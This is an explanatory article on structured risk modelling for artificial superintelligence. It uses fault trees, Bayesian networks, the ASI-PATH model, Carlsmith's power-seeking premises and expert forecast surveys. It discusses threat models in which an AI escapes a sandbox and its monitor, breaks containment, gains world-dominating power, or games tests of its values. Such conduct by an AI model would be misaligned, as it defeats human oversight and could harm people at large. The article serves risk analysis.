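# Structured Risk Modelling for Artificial Superintelligence

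## What a structured risk model is, and why superintelligence calls for one

A structured risk model sets out events and conditions and the relations between them, so that an analyst can work out the risk of some outcome. Nuclear engineers built the first large one in the 1970s to estimate how likely a reactor core was to melt down. Since 2016 a few researchers have tried something similar for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is significantly more capable than humans across a wide range of domains. Neither group could estimate the risk by counting past accidents, because there had been none.

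### Superintelligence, loss of control and the AI of late 2026

Definitions of superintelligence vary in strictness. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) requires an AI that exceeds humans "in all respects", while *Risk Analysis and Risk Management* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) requires only intelligence far beyond humanity's across a broad range of domains. The looser definition is more useful for risk work, since an AI that could outmanoeuvre every government would raise the same worries even if it were no better than humans at writing poetry.

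Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. The term needs to be defined each time it is used, because its meaning varies widely. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found researchers and regulators using it for anything from a permanent end of human oversight to a temporary deviation from intended behaviour. People could also lose control of a system well short of superintelligence. Barrett and Baum assume, for the purposes of their model, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, and that the outcome depends on what the AI then does.

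METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

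Forecasters have drawn opposite conclusions from METR's evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks this unlikely. He objects that the evidence bears only on the automation of AI research, not on the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that is superhuman at everything else. That step may depend on data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. The two sides can locate their disagreement only because both have split the forecast into stages.

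METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cited in September, predates METR's findings and judged that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control.

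### Risk, and two ways of being uncertain

Safety engineers describe a risk by asking three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*)? Probability covers only the second, so two risks can be equally likely and still very different, such as a 1% chance of a day's power cut and a 1% chance of human extinction.

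Likelihood involves two kinds of uncertainty. A commuter who has caught the same bus for years knows that it is late about one morning in ten, but another year of catching it won't help her predict whether it will be late tomorrow. Her uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from randomness in the world. A visitor at the same stop on a public holiday doesn't know whether the bus runs at all. The answer is in the timetable, which he hasn't seen, so his uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. Both might put the chance of a problem at 10%, but his estimate will change to 0 or 100% once he sees the timetable.

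Analysts' uncertainty about superintelligence comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. Humans either can or cannot build an ASI, but Barrett and Baum have to enter this in their model as a probability because nobody knows which is true. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces the ignorance to several causes, including little historical data, outsiders' lack of access to the AI models, and the way developers make them, by fitting billions of numbers to data instead of assembling parts whose function they understand. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that researchers have no settled method for finding out whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and that good scores on tests of its values may only mean that training taught it to game the tests.

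Research can reduce ignorance but not randomness, so it is useful to know which parts of a model are uncertain because of ignorance. A single probability doesn't show this, so some analysts prefer two figures, Belief and Plausibility, whose difference shows the gap in the evidence.

### Four diagrams and one small example

Suppose a developer runs an AI behind two safeguards. A sandbox (a closed computing environment) should keep the AI away from outside systems, and a monitor should detect any escape attempt and shut the AI down. If the AI makes a determined attempt to escape, the sandbox fails with probability 0.1 and the monitor with probability 0.2. The figures in this example are illustrative.

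A **fault tree** works backwards from a bad outcome, the "top event", to the combinations of events that could cause it. Gates join the events. Suppose a sandbox has a 0.1 chance of failing and a monitor has a 0.2 chance. If either safeguard alone would stop the AI, both have to fail, so the analyst joins the failures with an AND gate, which gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If instead each safeguard covers a different way out and the AI tries both, one failure is enough, so the analyst uses an OR gate. The chance that both hold is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the chance that at least one fails is 0.28, fourteen times the AND result. (Adding 0.1 and 0.2 would count the double failures twice.) Both calculations assume that the failures are independent. Bartel gives the standard counterexample, a pair of pumps that both fail because of the same bad maintenance. If the monitor always fails when the sandbox does,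 the chance that both fail is 0.1, not 0.02.

An **event tree** instead runs forwards from a starting event through successive branches. Here the starting event is the AI trying to get out. The first branch is whether the sandbox holds, and the second is whether the monitor catches the AI if the sandbox fails. The three paths end with the AI blocked, caught or loose, and the probability of each is found by multiplying the probabilities of the branches along it. For the second branch, analysts need the probability that the monitor fails *given that the sandbox has just failed*, which may be well above the general figure of 0.2. They often use fault trees to calculate the probabilities at an event tree's branches.

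A **Bayesian network** is a diagram of variables and arrows in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. To show why the two safeguards might fail together, we can add a variable for whether the AI is a skilled hacker, with a probability of 0.2, and draw arrows from it to both safeguards. Against a skilled hacker, the sandbox fails with probability 0.4 and the monitor with 0.6; otherwise the figures are 0.025 and 0.1. Averaged over the two cases, each safeguard is as reliable as before, but the chance that both fail is now (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.025 × 0.1) = 0.05, two and a half times the fault tree's result. The network can also be updated with new evidence. If a test reveals that the AI is a skilled hacker, the chance that both fail rises to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out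 that a standard Bayesian network cannot contain feedback loops. This limitation matters for superintelligence because an AI that improves itself is a feedback loop.

An **influence diagram** is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for a decision-maker's choices. For example, the developer might remove the software tools that an AI would use to break out. If this cuts a skilled hacker's chance of escaping the sandbox from 0.4 to 0.1, the chance of a double failure drops from 0.05 to 0.014. Removing the tools also makes the AI less useful, so someone still has to decide whether the reduction in risk is worth it.

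### From reactors to superintelligence

Early attempts to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster had little success. When the US Atomic Energy Commission studied the consequences of a major accident in 1957, some of the experts it consulted refused to give a figure because they considered such probabilities unknowable. In the mid-1960s a contractor produced estimates between one in a hundred million and one in ten quadrillion per year. Bartel observes that at the low end a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The Commission attributed much of the error to common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several components.

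In 1972 it tried again under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who recruited him, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study". More than fifty people worked for three years on the Reactor Safety Study, which appeared in final form in 1975. It broke a meltdown into chains of smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them through fault trees and event trees. It found that small coolant leaks mattered more than people had thought, and that the dramatic pipe breaks that had dominated reactor design mattered less.

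The Commission's chairman told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. In 1978, a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but concluded that the team had badly underestimated its own uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the new regulator, withdrew its support for the executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and a series of operator errors. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) notes that the study had identified both small coolant losses and operator errors as significant contributors to the risk.

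This partly vindicates modelling accidents that have never happened. One member of the Lewis panel later judged even the frequencies "more or less right", though officials had announced them with too much confidence. But Rasmussen's team had at least some failure records for pumps and valves, and the panel endorsed the calculations only for sequences with data behind them. Superintelligence has no parts with such a record, so the precedent supports mapping the pathways more than it supports trusting the resulting numbers.

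Barrett and Baum took roughly that approach in 2016 with ASI-PATH, a fault tree of pathways to a catastrophe caused by a self-improving superintelligence. They gave it no probabilities because many of the inputs were too uncertain to quantify without much more research. Researchers first added numbers in a neighbouring field, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, where Jackson and colleagues describe two proposals. One, published by Malcolm Murray's team in 2025, is a six-step method that combines how often attackers try, how often they complete each step and how much damage follows, with experts translating AI test scores into probabilities. The other uses a Bayesian network to estimate the chance that an AI-enabled threat crosses a set limit. Work on loss of control is more recent. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) splits the risk into misaligned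 motive, the capability to do harm and the evasion of monitoring, and divides these into 13 aspects for testing.

Carlucci and colleagues argue that every stage of quantitative modelling fails for loss of control: researchers have no established way to divide the pathways into steps, the historical rate of catastrophes is zero, and tests of what an AI is inclined to do are immature. They add that fault trees suit accidents in which some part breaks, whereas control might erode through many small changes, with no part failing and no clear starting event. The point about fault trees seems right, and anyone who draws one for ASI should expect it to miss pathways of that kind. The other three objections are stronger reasons to doubt confident numbers than to reject structured models. Carlucci and colleagues prefer methods that map who controls what inside a company. These are good at finding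 hazards but don't estimate how likely they are, and a government needs at least rough estimates to choose between precautions.

### How a model differs from a p(doom), a capability test and a safety case

The best-known probability estimates for AI catastrophe come without a model that a reader could inspect. "P(doom)" is shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Estimates collected by Axios include 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who added that anyone offering such numbers is "just giving you their gut feeling". Some of these people mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Two people who both answer 10% may disagree about every step leading to catastrophe.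 A structured model breaks one large guess into smaller ones, some of which can be informed by evidence, and lets a critic reject one part while keeping the rest. Many of its inputs will still be gut feelings, and the model doesn't turn them into measurements.

A capability test measures what an AI can do, such as how many security flaws it finds in a piece of software. Touzet and colleagues argue that these scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. In the sandbox example, a test showing that the AI was a skilled hacker raised the estimated chance of both safeguards failing from 0.05 to 0.24, but only because the network already linked hacking skill to each safeguard. Without those links, the score could not be used to estimate likelihood or harm.

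A safety case is the closest thing to a structured risk model, and people often confuse the two. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Its builder looks for the smallest body of evidence that would make the claim credible, whereas a risk modeller tries to map all the ways things could go wrong. Touzet and colleagues describe a common practice called substitution, in which the builder replaces an untestable claim with a related one that can be tested. That may be reasonable in an argument, but it is a poor way to map failures. They also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that a persuasive safety case can stop people looking for the failures it left out. A developer can still cite a risk model as evidence in a safety case, alongside evidence that doesn't describe a chain of events, such as a mathematical proof that a component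 behaves as specified.

### The order of the work

Analysts first define the decision that the model should inform, the outcome that counts as a catastrophe and the period it covers. Then they draw the pathways to that outcome. This stage deserves patience because, as Jackson and colleagues warn, choices about structure are hard to revisit later. Next, they collect and grade evidence for each step and turn it into probabilities. Where the evidence runs out, they ask experts and combine the answers when the experts disagree. Finally, they calculate a result and its uncertainty, test the model as far as is possible for an event that has never happened, and present it to the decision-makers.

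## Fixing the decision, the outcome and the time horizon

Analysts start from a decision because it determines how accurate the model has to be. Suppose a government will restrict an AI project if the risk of catastrophe is above 1%. If every plausible set of inputs gives a risk between 3% and 30%, the analysts can stop there, even though the range is wide. They would need to keep working if the range were 0.5% to 2%, because it includes the 1% threshold. The government might also permit the project, fund safety research, monitor the developer or wait. Waiting needs its own risk estimate because the developer would continue the project in the meantime.

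Analysts also need to know who is deciding. Barrett and Baum list governments, companies, universities, funding bodies, civil society and AI researchers as actors who could reduce the risk from ASI, and each controls different things. A government may be able to choose whether to set up a review board that can block dangerous research, while a company has to treat the board's creation as uncertain. The board may have no authority over research abroad and could overlook a secret project, so a model for one government has to treat foreign and secret projects as events outside that government's control. A model written for "policymakers" in general is likely to assume powers that no single policymaker has.

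### Thresholds and rankings

Officials may want to know whether an AI has crossed a risk limit, or which precaution would reduce the risk most. Jackson and colleagues argue that these questions need different models. A model for the first question has to be clear near the limit, while a model for the second has to get the causal paths right. Using one model for both makes systematic distortions more likely.

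In the sandbox example, the fault tree gave a 0.02 chance that both safeguards fail, and the Bayesian network gave 0.05. If the developer's limit is 0.03, whether the estimated risk is within the limit depends on which model the developer uses. A model that reached 0.05 without representing hacking skill would work equally well for this comparison. But it couldn't help the developer decide whether to take away the AI's hacking tools, because it has no path from the tools to the failures.

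Some errors can change whether a project appears to meet a risk threshold without changing how precautions rank. If a model understates the risk from every pathway by a factor of three, the best precaution still ranks first, but a project that is over the limit may appear to be under it. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current models produce something like a lower bound, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Jackson and colleagues suggest that lower bounds may be good enough for setting priorities, but that enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds.

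This slightly overstates the reliability of rankings, because the missing scenarios may be the ones in which a precaution works badly. Barrett and Baum suggest, for example, that review boards might be more effective against AI modelled partly on the human brain, which could require large dedicated projects, than against AI that emerges from existing networks. A funder whose model left out the second kind of AI would overrate review boards.

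### Defining the catastrophe

Barrett and Baum deliberately leave "major global catastrophe" undefined, giving only human extinction as an example. They regard the definition as a moral question that doesn't affect their model. This is reasonable for a diagram without numbers, but nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe without knowing how severe an event must be to count as one.

The one position they do take, that losing control to an ASI is not in itself a catastrophe, has a large effect on the model. ASI-PATH has six conditions, all of which must hold for a catastrophe to happen:

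1. It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. Someone builds a "seed AI" that can start the process.
3. Containment fails, so that the ASI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

If losing control were itself the catastrophe, only the first three conditions would be needed. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that those three hold and, if they do, a 30% chance that the other three hold as well. The risk is then 3% on Barrett and Baum's assumption and 10% without it. Dropping the assumption also changes the value of precautions. Research on giving AI safe goals acts on the fourth condition, so in this model it would do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Barrett and Baum call their assumption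 contestable and don't advocate it. A government that values human self-rule for its own sake should probably reject it, or at least ask for both figures.

A risk estimate depends on its time horizon as well as the harm it covers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading AI models forecast the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Their median forecast was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Without a date, "the risk" could mean any of these figures. The models also forecast human disempowerment as a separate outcome, which avoids having to decide whether it counts as a catastrophe.

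### What an expert panel forecast in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a useful example because it asked about two very different harms and varied the assumptions. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters (people who have predicted accurately in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public answer alongside them.

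The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%.

The two thresholds in that definition differ greatly in scale, since a bad train crash can kill 50 people, while $100 billion is the cost of a very destructive hurricane. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems and, less often, transport accidents. The 62% is therefore relevant to emergency planners, insurers and whoever would investigate such an event, but it is little evidence about superintelligence. Experts also gave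 a 50% chance that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035 and 16% by 2031, so a government that wants an investigation body in place beforehand has less time than the 2050 date suggests.

Another question concerned an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years. The panel answered it under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030: a slow one, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' median *conditional* forecasts appear below, with their *unconditional* forecast, which assumes neither scenario.

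| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety today would use the middle row, since it doesn't know which scenario it is in. The other rows are more useful for deciding what to monitor. If rapid progress goes with five times the risk this century, it is worth paying to find out early whether progress is rapid and preparing measures that would take effect if it is. The 10% figure is not an estimate of the risk from superintelligence, because AI could match the best humans in 2030 without becoming an ASI, an ASI could arrive decades later in the slow scenario, and a weaker AI might cause the deaths.

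Forecasters also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others saw the main non-AI dangers as independent of it. Modellers should specify, for instance, whether to attribute a pandemic to AI if its makers used an AI to design the virus.

Even a carefully worded question can exclude a relevant event. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. Forecasting whether governments would intervene at all would have required a different question.

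### Why a conditional forecast is not the effect of a policy

The table doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk this century from 10% to 2%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains why with an election example. Forecasters could say that a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026 without believing that a Democratic win would harm the economy. The economy might already be bad before the election, which would turn voters against the Republican president, and then stay bad into 2027.

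Something similar could be true of AI. Suppose there is an even chance of an AI race between governments, and that progress is rapid with probability 0.9 if there is a race and 0.1 if there isn't. Suppose too that the risk of catastrophe is 11% with a race and 1% without, whatever the speed of progress. The chance of a race is then 90% given rapid progress and 10% given slow progress. The risk of catastrophe is therefore (0.9 × 11%) + (0.1 × 1%) = 10% given rapid progress, and (0.1 × 11%) + (0.9 × 1%) = 2% given slow progress. These invented inputs reproduce the panel's figures for 2100. Yet a law that slowed AI without changing the chance of a race wouldn't reduce the risk, which would be 6% at either speed, the average of the risks with and without a race.

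This is an extreme case, and slowing AI down would probably help somewhat. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, which is a causal reason for higher risk. But the survey didn't measure how much of the eight-point gap this effect explains, and few policies could move the world all the way from the rapid scenario to the slow one.

One remedy is to ask about more combinations of conditions. If forecasters gave separate answers for rapid and slow progress with and without a race, the invented example would show no difference between the speeds. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 branches, which would be far too many to ask humans about but would only somewhat raise the cost of using AI forecasters. At least one company is trying something like this, though there are no studies of how well it works. The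 Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

In an influence diagram, the analyst draws arrows from the policy only to the things it would change. Choosing slower progress then leaves the probability of a race unchanged, unless the analyst has a reason to think the policy would affect it. The diagram can still be wrong, but a critic can see which arrow to object to.

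People also tend to drop the conditions when they repeat conditional forecasts. To turn the panel's answers into an unconditional forecast, an analyst would need the probability of each scenario. An earlier LEAP report appeared to give one of these probabilities, a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that the question had actually asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone who expects 23% of a panel to choose a scenario may think the scenario itself is much more or less likely than 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording.

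### Disagreements that come from the question

Suppose two experts both believe that there is a 20% chance that humans lose control to an ASI by 2100, and a 25% chance that such a loss of control would kill more than a tenth of humanity. Asked for the probability of "an AI catastrophe", one answers 20% because she counts the loss of control. The other counts only the deaths and answers 5%. Their answers differ by a factor of four only because they define "catastrophe" differently.

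Published surveys can cause the same confusion because they define catastrophe differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and they judged that 18 of the risks each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. MIT's definition of "catastrophic" requires at least a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. In LEAP, $100 billion in damage would count only towards the smaller harm event.

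The definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. LEAP's medians imply about a 16% chance of that smaller event by 2031 from all AI causes together, whereas MIT's experts gave at least 10% to each of 18 risks. Intangible harms, which LEAP leaves out, might explain the rest, or the two groups might really disagree.

Some disagreements remain even when people answer the same question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI estimated the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group said 20% and the sceptics said 0.12%. Rewording the question is unlikely to close a gap of more than a hundredfold.

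### A sample specification

A specification for ASI-PATH's six conditions could take as its decision-maker the technology minister of a country with one leading AI developer. By 30 June 2027 she must choose whether to permit the developer's AI to design and train its successors without human approval at each step, to permit this only inside a tested containment system, or to forbid it for a year and monitor progress. The outcome is the death, within a five-year period ending by 31 December 2050, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start, caused by the actions of a superintelligence that arose through self-improvement. Any developer's AI counts, at home or abroad, although the minister controls only one developer. Deaths that people cause by misusing a weaker AI do not count. The model reports loss of control separately and does not treat it as a catastrophe in itself. It assumes no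 particular speed of AI progress and that other countries keep their present laws whichever option she chooses. For each option, the minister wants the probability of the outcome, a range around it, and a list of which of the six conditions her choice would affect.

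## Drawing the pathways to catastrophe

Once they have fixed the outcome, analysts work backwards to the events that could cause it. Barrett and Baum start ASI-PATH with two conditions joined by an AND gate. An ASI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world, and it then acts unsafely. They split each of these into three, which gives the model its six conditions. The probability of catastrophe is

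P = P1 × P2 × P3 × P4 × P5 × P6

where each factor is the probability of one condition *given that all the earlier ones hold*.

| Factor | Condition | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | AI can become superintelligent by improving itself | Physics or the limits of human ability |
| P2 | Someone builds a seed AI | Technical failure, or a ban |
| P3 | Containment fails | Limits on self-improvement, or a secure enclosure |
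| P4 | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Good design or training |
| P5 | The AI does not make its own goals safe | Very intelligent minds might become cooperative, as some researchers argue |
| P6 | Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely | A credible threat, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that none would work |

P4 is the chance that attempts to make an AI's goals safe will fail in a world where someone has built a seed AI and containment has already failed. In that world, the developers were probably careless or the AI unusually capable. Either would make unsafe goals more likely, so P4 is probably higher than the general chance that such attempts fail.

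Timing also connects the factors. Barrett and Baum cite arguments that a seed AI built early would have worse hardware and software, so it would improve itself more slowly, which would make it easier to contain. But an early date leaves less time to learn how to make its goals safe. Evidence that a seed AI will arrive in 2030 instead of 2045 should therefore lower P3 and raise P4.

ASI-PATH treats catastrophe as certain once all six conditions hold, but the minister's specification defines it as the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Before using the formula, her analysts have to either define "acting unsafely" as causing those deaths or add a seventh factor for the chance that unsafe action causes them. They also have to allow for more than one seed AI. If five developers each build one by 2050, and each AI has an independent 10% chance of escaping containment, P3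 should be 41%, the chance that at least one escapes.

### Two branches of ASI-PATH

The six conditions are too broad to show where most precautions would act, so Barrett and Baum add more detail below them. A seed AI could be a copy of a whole human brain, which would require scanning a brain, turning the scan into a digital model and running it. It could also have a new design, and they list an AI with roughly human abilities in every respect, a specialist that is good at AI research but worse than humans at most other things, and an AI based partly on the brain. The specialist is the closest match for the AI-assisted research that METR studied at Anthropic.

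This branch also has three catch-all nodes: "other seed AI", "other novel design" and "other AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The last covers human-level AI that doesn't emerge from a network of simpler AIs. Catch-alls make the tree logically complete, since any seed AI must belong somewhere in it, but they don't make it informative, because nobody can collect evidence about an unspecified category. If analysts give a catch-all a large share of the probability, they should try to work out what is in it.

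Barrett and Baum add a decision node for review boards and draw a separate arrow from it to each node at the bottom of the branch. A single arrow to "someone builds a seed AI" would be simpler but would imply that the boards work equally well against every kind of seed AI.

The goal-safety branch is more repetitive. It covers three kinds of attempt to make the AI's goals safe: those that rely on mathematical proofs, those that train the AI towards safe goals as it improves itself, and all others. Each can fail in five ways: nobody makes the attempt, the theory is wrong, someone implements the theory badly, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, the period of rapid or gradual self-improvement. This gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 nodes, so Barrett and Baum draw the repeated parts once, as modules labelled X and Y. A decision to fund safety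 research could affect all 30 nodes by different amounts.

Barrett and Baum also draw the goal-safety branch a second way, organised by safety measures, but they are unsure of its logic. Developers could build four kinds of measure into the seed AI before takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to later correction, and others. They could also take measures during takeoff. If any one of these is enough, all of them have to fail before the goals are unsafe, and the gates should be ANDs. If the AI needs every one, since safe goals may be useless if they change during takeoff, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, and the gates should be ORs. Barrett and Baum label both gates "AND/OR?" and suggest giving a probability to each combination.

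The choice between AND and OR gates can matter more than the probabilities assigned to the measures. Suppose that each of the four early measures has a 0.5 probability of failing, as do the measures during takeoff taken together, and that all the failures are independent. If both gates are ANDs, human attempts fail with probability 3%. If both are ORs, they fail with probability 97%. The two mixed cases give 47% and 53%. An analyst who considers all four combinations equally likely would get an average of 50%, but should also report the four results because the average alone doesn't show how much the answer depends on the gates.

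It is easy to choose the wrong gate. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then restate this as an AI becoming superintelligent *and* escaping containment. Only the second version makes sense, because an AI that never becomes superintelligent can't dominate the world, however weak its enclosure is. If the two safeguards fail independently with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the probability of containment failure is 0.2 with an AND gate and 0.7 with an OR gate. A simple check for each gate is to imagine a case in which only one input happens and ask whether the output would follow.

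### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known quantified chain of this kind is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over people would help them. He worries mainly that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so a capable planner with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to seek power. He asks whether such power-seeking will lead by 2070 to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

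| Premise, given the earlier ones | Probability | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Building these systems is possible and affordable | 65% | The pace of AI progress |
| Developers have strong reasons to build them | 80% | Simpler AI tools might do the same work |
| Avoiding harmful power-seeking is much harder than building a system that looks good enough to deploy | 40% | Training may remove most of the problem, and tests may expose the rest |
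| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may come first and prompt a response |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | People may still regain control after the damage |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Carlsmith had thought about this premise least |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5%. He called this figure "highly-unstable". Low values for every premise gave about 1% and high values gave about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. In a later post about leaving the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. This isn't a second revision of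 the earlier estimate, because it has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to the six premises.

The first premise looks much more likely now than it did in 2021. Raising it alone to 95% would increase the product only to 7.5%. But Carlsmith gave 40% to the difficulty of avoiding power-seeking partly because researchers might have 50 years to work on it. If the systems arrive soon, that figure should rise too, and at 60% the product would be 11%. People who update one premise at a time can easily miss that a change in one affects another.

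Carlsmith's 5% estimate can't be copied directly into ASI-PATH. His systems need not be superintelligent or improve themselves, and no single system has to dominate the world. He treats permanent disempowerment as almost certainly a catastrophe, whereas Barrett and Baum assume that losing control is not in itself a catastrophe. ASI-PATH also has separate conditions for deterrence and for an AI that makes its own goals safe, while Carlsmith has no separate premise for either.

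### Whether long chains understate the risk

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance and put the overall chance at 2%. By the time Trump had passed four of them, prediction markets put his chance of passing the last two at 74%, while Silver's figures implied 25%. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses this case to describe three mistakes. People don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough to account for the earlier ones having happened. They treat stages as necessary when there are other routes to the outcome. And they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%, so adding stages pushes the overall estimate towards zero. At 50% per stage, three stages give 12.5% and six give 1.6%.

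Nate Soares, another AI researcher, made the same objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He suspected that the 5% mostly reflected the number of steps. His own estimate was 77% using a shorter version with three premises, and it fell to 69% when he tried all six. He also pointed out that survival can be written as a chain of conditions. For example, it might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that the chance of survival was 22.5%. On this view, a modeller can influence the result just by choosing which outcome has to satisfy all the conditions.

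Carlsmith replied that some events do require many things to happen. The chance of being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, just after winning the lottery, *should* be tiny. The modeller should find the real divisions in the argument and, where a hidden factor drives several steps, make that factor a premise. He didn't accept Soares's survival chain as it stood, because humanity might survive without all three conditions. He agreed that his 5% was a lower bound, but would have added only a percentage point or two for the routes it left out. He had also tried a three-premise version, which again gave about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, since he had deliberately made the two versions consistent.

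Soares had some success with one step, arguing that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would usually be able to do far worse, so few AIs would stop in between. Carlsmith was sympathetic and had been considering changing his 40% for that step. Doubling that figure alone would raise the total to about 10%.

Listing alternative routes can also inflate a forecast. TFD notes in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* that people who overestimate the chance of each route will overestimate the total, often without calculating it explicitly. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one happens, but if the true figure is 2% each, the total is 18%. Breaking a forecast into stages also has a respectable record. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that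 its top forecasters did this all the time.

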